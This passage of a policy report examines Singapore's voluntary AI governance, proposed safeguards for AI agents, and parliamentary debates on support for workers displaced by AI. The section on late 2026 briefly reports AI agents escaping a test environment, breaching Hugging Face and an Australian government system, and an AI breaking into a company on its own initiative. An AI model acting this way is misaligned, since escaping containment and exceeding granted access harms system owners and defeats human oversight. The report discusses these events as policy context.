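First, many AI harms are already illegal, and regulators enforce the law. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the authorities issued a directive to Meta over impersonation scams in September 2025, and three more to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026. Second, Parliament can close a specific gap quickly, as it did when it passed the ban on manipulated election content in about five weeks. Third, testing lets regulators learn what works before they make it compulsory, and lets companies design products around clear tests instead of guessing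 what a law means. Lim expects buyers, insurers and business partners to turn some voluntary standards into practical requirements.

He adds that a small country's laws alone cannot change how foreign laboratories build their models. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) support the case with a different argument. They call Singapore's approach "quasi-regulation", in which the government influences companies without formal rules, and reject the assumption that every country must end up with a general AI law. Such a law is hard to get right, partly because AI is hard to define precisely. They also note that Singapore can legislate faster than many countries, which makes waiting less risky.

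Parliament's speed is an advantage only once someone has noticed the harm. Lim himself writes that the system moves fastest on the harms most visible to citizens, such as scams and election deepfakes. Unfair hiring software is much less visible, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. The argument from speed is therefore weakest for the automated decisions that Tay and Yeo asked about.

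Lim's examples of enforcement include the S$1 million in penalties over the SingHealth case, a cyberattack in which hackers stole patients' records. The penalties show that Singapore enforces binding laws, but they are little evidence of whether companies follow voluntary AI guidelines. Insurers may not be ready to enforce those guidelines either. Bolivar wrote in *Rogue AI breach exposes cyber coverage gap for brokers* that insurers had never drafted policies for an AI model that breaks into a company on its own initiative.

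People harmed by AI also have limited routes to compensation. Singapore has no product liability law, as Allen and colleagues point out, so victims have to rely on contract, negligence or statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. Someone who did not buy the AI product would often have to prove negligence, which is difficult without access to the company's records.

The manpower ministry's point about foreign laws is fair. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but existing systems have a year to comply, and those in finance, education and health have another six months (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Useful evidence will therefore not arrive before 2027. But the effects of voluntary guidelines are also uncertain, and none of MDDI's replies to MPs included figures on how many organisations follow the Model AI Governance Framework. If the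 government wants to wait for evidence from abroad, it could meanwhile collect its own on the voluntary guidelines.

### Scholars who want binding rules

The scholarly case for binding rules is mostly about South-east Asia as a whole. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025), a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, argued that growing risks call for more binding regulation across the region, starting with countries that have the technical capacity to enforce it. Trajano called Singapore's flexible approach a "double-edged sword" because it keeps the country competitive and makes it easier to cooperate with partners abroad, but Singapore might be missing an opportunity to lead the region on binding rules. Trajano cited the Cybersecurity Act as proof that Singapore could lead on them.

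Trajano's argument is more about leadership than about any failure of voluntary rules in Singapore. It is also partly out of date. No country in the region had a dedicated AI law when Trajano wrote, but Vietnam now has one, so Singapore can no longer be the first.

Kashyap, also writing about the whole region, gives a more practical reason. Existing consumer and data protection laws may not adequately cover the risk that AI makes bad decisions about people. To assess that risk, regulators need evidence from both the supplier that built the system and the institution that uses it. A hospital can supervise the doctors who use a diagnostic tool, for example, but it needs the supplier's test results to know how often the tool fails. Lim identifies a similar weakness in Singapore's approach, which works best when there is a local organisation to hold responsible and is less suited to a failure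 in the underlying model or an attack from abroad.

### The change in late 2026

Those weaknesses became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. That month, Teo said the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). Wong raised the breach in his National Day Rally speech in August.

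On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). The comparison supports binding rules, since airlines cannot choose whether to follow safety regulations. But she added that AI safeguards needed more research and testing. For the present, she listed AI Verify, the Model AI Governance Framework and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as tools.

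Five days later Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". He had joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration on frontier AI, the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols and governments to coordinate standards. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

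Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further at the United Nations on 26 September. He said countries should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed commitments for later, like the UN's convention on climate change. Balakrishnan also suggested a body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). He did not present a draft treaty, and a framework convention can take years to produce obligations that affect companies.

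Critics have so far paid little attention to the contrast between this support for a treaty and the voluntary rules at home. Much of the contrast is reasonable, because Balakrishnan was talking about losing control of AI systems and about weapons of mass destruction, risks that Singapore cannot prevent alone, while most domestic guidelines concern organisations that use AI. The contrast is harder to justify for measures that Singapore could take itself, such as requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

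#### High-risk safeguards under study

At least three Singaporean MPs filed questions about the risks of AI agents for the next parliamentary sitting. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government system in June. In a written reply on 6 October, Teo said Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) linked the study to the growing autonomy of AI systems. Teo also said no Singapore government agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent.

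The next day the PAP's Alex Yam asked whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but took weeks to tell the government there. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state at MDDI, said that Singapore welcomed companies taking responsibility but could not "just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He is right that criminals will not report themselves, but that does not justify letting legitimate developers decide whether to report. Tan did not cite any duty to report, though he said that the government would keep reviewing the reporting rules.

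AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) also quoted him saying the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its frameworks for agents. MDDI had told Andre Low the same thing in almost the same words a year earlier. MDDI published the agent framework between the two statements, but it still could not tell MPs what the review had concluded about binding rules.

Teo said on 2 October that the greater the potential impact of an AI action, the stronger the safeguards and human oversight should be. She also said that AI companies' own protections were insufficient, because malicious users could turn to models that anyone can download (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*). On 14 October IMDA announced three initiatives, including a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026,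 *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). Accreditation should make test results more trustworthy, and the government would probably need qualified testers before it could require testing by law.

#### Who answers for an agent?

On 4 November the PAP's Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where people and companies could check an AI agent's identity and permissions. Jasmin Lau, by then senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim, saying that trust depended on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it. In AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), she described several projects that could partly meet this aim. MAS is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before it carries out a financial transaction, and the government's technology agency is building an internal registry of public-sector agents and the officers responsible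 for them.

Lau said a national registry "may eventually be needed" but did not commit to one. A registry could identify the person responsible for an agent, but would not by itself determine what that person owes anyone the agent harms.

The government introduced two bills on 3 November, one on sentencing for scams and one on fisheries, according to CNA's *Introduction of government Bills* (2026). There has since been no sign of an AI bill or a public consultation on the high-risk safeguards that Teo mentioned in October. Companies therefore still don't know which uses of AI the government considers high-risk, or how long they would have to comply if the safeguards became law.

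## Does support for workers match the expected disruption?

In May 2026 Parliament agreed unanimously that AI should not bring "jobless growth", but MPs still disagree about how much help to give people who lose their jobs. The government has since expanded training, but by late November it had not changed its payments to jobseekers or the rules on giving notice of layoffs.

### How many jobs could AI affect?

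The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that about 77% of workers in Singapore had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with about 60% across advanced economies. A job is exposed if AI could do or help with many of its tasks. The IMF expected AI to help about half of these workers more than it competed with them, because their jobs involve judgement or responsibility that people are reluctant to hand to a machine. The other half, nearly 40% of all workers, faced a greater risk.

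Even for them, exposure does not mean job loss. A firm first has to buy the technology, make it work and decide that it needs fewer people. It may instead give staff other tasks, or win enough new business to keep them all. Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, gave the results of the government's first survey on the subject in his *Response Speech at Motion*. About three in ten firms had adopted AI, and about 6% of those had reduced headcount, which is roughly 2% of all firms.

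The survey counts firms, so a bank that cuts 500 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one. It may also miss firms that kept their staff but hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Even so, it contradicts the unqualified statement in Gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026) that AI is "not replacing humans".

Layoffs, which Singapore calls retrenchments, have risen from a low level. *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (Joyce Lim, 2026) reports a preliminary count of 4,800 in the third quarter of 2026, the most since late 2020 but still only 2 for every 1,000 employees. Total employment grew by 27,700 in the same quarter, mostly among foreigners, and unemployment among citizens rose slightly to 3.1%.

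Vacancies fell from 77,700 in December 2025 to 73,300 in March 2026, as Salim (2026) reported in *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 of 2026 as job vacancies drop*. That is still many times the number of layoffs, but the two don't match well. Jasmin Lau, who became acting manpower minister in July, said in November that more of the vacancies were in construction and marine work, which foreigners usually do. The people losing their jobs are mostly professionals, managers, executives and technicians (PMETs). Ng Wei Kai (2026), in *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*, gave figures showing how their position has changed:

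| Measure | Ten years ago | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PMETs' share of retrenched workers | 60% to 70% | About 90% |
| Retrenched workers with a new job within six months | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| Retrenched workers with a new job within a year | 77.9% | 69.8% |

PMETs have stayed at about 60% of the workforce, so growth in their share of the workforce does not explain their share of layoffs. AI may not explain it either. Lau attributed most of the restructuring to events such as tariff changes and conflict in the Middle East, and said AI was not yet displacing workers, though some firms were hiring more slowly while they tried out AI.

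Graduates would feel the disruption first. In *Speech by Jamus Lim On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition* (2026), the WP's Jamus Lim, an economist, said around one in four recent graduates had not found full-time work. Education minister Desmond Lee had attributed the decline to the end of a post-pandemic hiring surge. Lim replied that about 85% of recent graduates had been in permanent jobs a decade ago, compared with about 70% in 2020, so a return to the level just before the pandemic was little comfort. This fall began before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can't be its main cause.

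### The May motion

Ng Chee Meng, a PAP MP who leads the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), moved the motion "An AI Transition with No Jobless Growth" on 5 May. It called for fair, inclusive growth and support for workers and businesses. Parliament passed it the next day after seven hours of debate, as Koh and Goh (2026) reported in *Parliament supports motion on ‘no jobless growth’ amid AI disruption*.

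The motion set no targets, so every party could easily support it. Gov.sg later explained "no jobless growth" partly as raising productivity without raising unemployment. Anyone can check that against official figures, but the unemployment rate does not show whether people had to take worse jobs.

Ng Chee Meng asked for earlier notice of layoffs so that career centres could help workers sooner. At the time, firms with at least 10 employees had to notify the Ministry of Manpower (MOM) within five working days after telling the workers. Tan said the government would like to be notified by a worker's last day "as far as possible". This would be a small change, since firms sent more than three-quarters of their 2025 notifications at least a week before the last day.

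The union leader also wanted more professionals to qualify for the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme, which makes temporary payments to people who lose their jobs involuntarily. He proposed moving its income limit closer to the median pay of professionals, managers and executives. His PAP colleague Patrick Tay put that median at S$8,400 a month, according to Petir's *PAP MPs call for an AI transition with no jobless growth* (2026). Tan promised to study the idea.

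### What the Jobseeker Support Scheme pays

As of May, the scheme paid up to S$6,000 over six months: S$1,500 in the first month, S$1,250 in the second, S$1,000 in the third and S$750 in each of the last three. Only workers who had earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less over the previous year qualified. A worker at that limit would have earned S$30,000 in six months, so the scheme replaced at most 20% of their pay.

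In *Speech by Andre Low On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition* (2026), the WP's Andre Low proposed replacing this with redundancy insurance. It would pay 40% of a worker's last salary for up to six months, with no income limit and no monthly reductions. Low compared it to the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings system, because employers and employees would both contribute.

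Higher earners would qualify but would get less than 40% of their pay, because a footnote to the speech caps payments at 40% of the median income. Assuming a median of about S$5,000, the most anyone could receive is S$2,000 a month, or S$12,000 in all. The table compares the plans on that assumption and represents Ng Chee Meng's change as a limit of S$8,400 with the same payments as now.

| Previous monthly pay | Scheme in May 2026 | Limit raised to S$8,400 | WP insurance |
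|---|---|---|---|
| S$2,000 | S$6,000 (50%) | S$6,000 (50%) | S$4,800 (40%) |
| S$5,000 | S$6,000 (20%) | S$6,000 (20%) | S$12,000 (40%) |
| S$5,100 | Nothing | S$6,000 (20%) | S$12,000 (39%) |
| S$8,400 | Nothing | S$6,000 (12%) | S$12,000 (24%) |
| S$12,000 | Nothing | Nothing | S$12,000 (17%) |

*Total over six months without work, with the share of previous pay in brackets.*

Raising the limit would help many professionals, but the present scheme would replace only about an eighth of their pay unless the payments rose too. The insurance is much more generous to them but less generous to anyone who earned under S$2,500 a month. To avoid leaving low earners worse off, the WP would need to keep some form of the present scheme for them.

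The WP would charge 0.1% of salary for the insurance, split between employer and employee, or about S$5 a month for a median earner. That is low but not unreasonable. At the current rate, about 8 in every 1,000 employees lose their jobs each year. If each had earned the average wage and drew 40% of it for the full six months, payouts would total 0.16% of all wages. The payout cap and early returns to work would lower this, perhaps to about 0.1%. Payouts would be far higher in a recession, so the fund would need reserves or government backing.

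Low also complained that the falling payments act as a "countdown" that pushes people into the first job on offer. AsiaOne's *MOM reviewing worker support measures as retrenchments hit highest level since 2020* (2026) reported that about four in ten retrenched workers who find new jobs earn less than before, with a median pay cut of about 25%. But this is weak evidence for Low's complaint, because many of those workers earned too much to receive the payments. Tan defended the design on the grounds that long unemployment harms careers and that people need the most help in the first two or three months. Research from other countries gives both of them some support, since it finds that more generous benefits usually lengthen the search for work and sometimes lead to better jobs.

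### Dividends, tax credits and hiring

The WP's Gerald Giam proposed a national AI equity fund, which would collect money from companies that benefit greatly from AI and pay every adult citizen S$500 a year, rising over time. With roughly three million adult citizens, the payments would cost about S$1.5 billion in the first year. The government would have to decide which profits come from AI, and companies would have an incentive to argue that theirs do not. Giam wanted every citizen to share in the gains, including those whose jobs are safe, and did not intend the money to replace lost income.

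Low wanted to influence companies before they cut jobs. Singapore gives firms extra tax deductions for training and for AI spending, whether they keep their workers or replace them. His proposed Retraining Tax Credit would go only to firms that could show they had retrained an existing worker for a role using AI. Tan answered that such incentives already existed, citing the SkillsFuture Enterprise Credit, which helps firms pay for workforce programmes. He told another MP, Yip Hon Weng, that one grant for redesigning jobs requires companies to support wage growth and retention. The tax deductions have no such condition. Tan did not respond to Low's proposed AI Gains Audit, an annual report to Parliament on how the gains in the four AI mission sectors are divided between wages and profits.

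Jamus Lim thought both parties were wrong to put retraining and preventing layoffs ahead of promoting new jobs. He argued that AI had so far displaced few workers but had already slowed hiring. He wanted to expand the Graduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT) into a national programme that offers a job to trainees who perform well. He also wanted the civil service to stop requiring degrees from applicants who can prove their skills in another way.

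Lau's remarks in November support his diagnosis. But layoffs have risen since he spoke, and a traineeship does little for a 50-year-old manager, one of the people he described in his speech.

### "A more pessimistic premise"

Tan rejected both the insurance and the equity fund, saying they rested on "a more pessimistic premise" that Singaporeans were passive passengers who could not steer the journey and could only rely on support. He called the proposals a settlement that accepted mass displacement as inevitable. He said Singapore's tradition was to invest in people, and that the government had spent over S$10 billion in five years on local workforce programmes.

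Low asked how Tan had read that premise into the speeches, and said that a strong safety net would let people take risks and embrace AI's opportunities, and did not exclude training. Giam denied that his fund was "compensation for failure" and asked how workers would get a direct share of the gains. Tan replied that they would get it through higher real incomes, according to Mothership's *WP MPs' proposals for AI disruption payouts are 'pessimistic'* (2026). He added that a new skills agency would have clear performance targets for better wages and career progression.

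Low's argument is stronger than Tan's. People buy insurance against events they don't expect to happen, and the government already pays cash to people who lose their jobs. Tan's better point was that the existing scheme combines money with help in finding work. But an insurance scheme could require the same job search, so this is a reason to add that condition to Low's plan.

### From the Economic Strategy Review to the August debate

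The government had meanwhile set up the Economic Strategy Review to look for new sources of growth and jobs. Lau told Parliament in May that the review would recommend more targeted support for professionals, including possible improvements to Jobseeker Support, and was studying earlier notice of layoffs. The final report, released on 24 June, included ideas for helping jobseekers (Oh, 2026, *Singapore releases Economic Strategy Review Final Report, with more detailed proposals*). On these points the government had moved towards Ng Chee Meng's position and, more slowly, towards the WP's.

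Parliament returned to the subject on 5 August, when Jamus Lim and his WP colleague Kenneth Tiong moved a motion on the economy. *MPs call for stronger support for workers, debate retrenchment and skills training* (Chin, 2026) described a nine-hour debate in which retrenchment benefits, the lump sums employers pay to workers they lay off, featured prominently. A non-binding national guideline recommends two weeks' pay for each year of service. Pritam Singh wanted a legal minimum, arguing that most employers already paid and that the law would mainly protect workers whose employers did not. Patrick Tay preferred to rely on collective agreements and stronger measures against firms that ignore the guideline.

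Dinesh Vasu Dash, a minister of state, said the government's blueprint already made recommendations similar to the WP's, according to CNA's *WP asks for 'updated growth model' that benefits workers* (2026). He also said the government would consult unions and employers before deciding whether to legislate, as Liew (2026) reported in *Unions, employers to be consulted on legislating retrenchment benefits*. The PAP amended the motion and passed it over the WP's dissent.

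Lau told Parliament in October that about 88% of employers paid the benefits. About one in five of the rest cited financial difficulties. That leaves nearly 10% of all employers that gave some other reason, although some of them said they had helped workers in other ways. Because most employers already pay, a legal minimum would cost them little, as Singh argued. In November Lau said MOM might restrict access to foreign workers or grants for firms that could pay but refused. That could be a strong deterrent, but it would not give workers a right to the money.

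### Wong's ten-year transition and the first job

On 8 October, Wong defended the overall approach, saying Singapore would protect every worker rather than every job. He said companies could still lay people off, but only as a last resort, and that they should pay benefits, give advance notice and inform the unions. He also said that unions administer some of the grants for transforming companies, and that firms taking these grants are expected to help their workers reskill (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*).

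Four days later Wong described a transition in which Singapore deploys AI at scale over about a decade, which would give workers time to retrain. Devaraj reported that Wong called this road harder but more sustainable. The government's tax deduction on AI spending may work against that pace, because it lasts only two years and so encourages firms to buy early. Many industries that employ professionals also compete internationally, so their employers will not set the pace by Singapore's needs alone.

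Wong was most specific about young workers. New employees often learn by doing routine work that AI can now do. He warned firms not to automate that learning away and said the government was working with employers and unions so that firms keep training junior staff. Tay had called the danger a "broken rung" at the start of a career. Each firm has a reason to spend less on junior staff and hire experienced people trained elsewhere, so an appeal to employers is unlikely to be enough without funding or conditions.

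Zaidi (2026) reported in *Acting Manpower Minister Jasmin Lau on supporting fresh graduates and retrenched workers* that the government was considering a structured training programme for at least 1,000 of next year's graduates, with wage and training support for employers. This would be close to what Jamus Lim requested, but on a smaller scale. Singapore's universities produce well over 15,000 graduates a year, so 1,000 places would cover fewer than one in 15.

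### What has changed since May

| Area | May 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker Support | Up to S$6,000 over six months, for people who earned S$5,000 a month or less | No change announced; MOM is considering covering more people for longer |
| Notice of layoffs | To MOM within five working days of telling workers | Under review with the Employment Act |
| Retrenchment benefits | Non-binding guideline | Non-binding guideline; MOM is considering action against firms that can pay but refuse |
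| Training and job matching | Two separate agencies | One agency since 1 July |
| AI tools | Free access promised with selected courses | Six months' free access since 16 September |
| Graduates | GRIT traineeships | Longer, more structured traineeships planned |

The government has acted faster on training than on income support. Tiong asked for free AI tools for everyone, but Tan tied them to courses so that they would go to people serious about learning. Lau has said that support payments for middle-income PMETs "would have to be improved". Details will come soon, according to Zaidi's *Jobseeker support measures must evolve with workers' needs* (2026), and CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026) described the scheme as still under review on 19 November.

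### Does retraining lead to jobs?

The government's case depends on whether its support for workers matches the expected disruption, and it has offered little evidence that it does. Tan cited the S$10 billion in spending and more than 1,600 AI courses. The NTUC says over 300,000 workers have benefited from its company training committees, which link training to changes at a particular firm. None of these figures measures how many people found a job, or a better one, because of a course. MDDI told Parliament that the AI apprenticeship programme has a good placement rate, but the programme trains a small number of people for specialist roles.

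Weaker demand or a larger share of specialised workers could also have caused the fall in re-employment, so it doesn't prove that training has failed. Showing that training works would require comparing people who retrained with similar people who did not. Randomised trials in the United States have found lasting earnings gains from some programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry, and weaker results from general retraining. These findings favour the company committees and Singapore's career conversion programmes, which train people for a specific role, over a large catalogue of courses.

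Foo Cexiang, a minister of state for manpower, wants to improve job matching for people who reskill, as Chin (2026) reported in *New MOS Foo Cexiang wants to help workers switch sectors*. A new agency that handles both training and job placement is well suited to do this. It could also publish the employment and pay of people who complete each type of course.

Lau said most employers who hire from another industry want workers to complete retraining first, so a retrenched worker may need several months of income before a new employer will consider them. Singaporeans aged 40 and over can claim a separate allowance of up to S$3,000 a month for selected full-time courses, but a 35-year-old software engineer who earned S$7,000 a month qualifies for neither that allowance nor Jobseeker Support. Lau has said MOM is considering removing age limits on its schemes, which would help that engineer retrain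 even if the income limit stayed the same.
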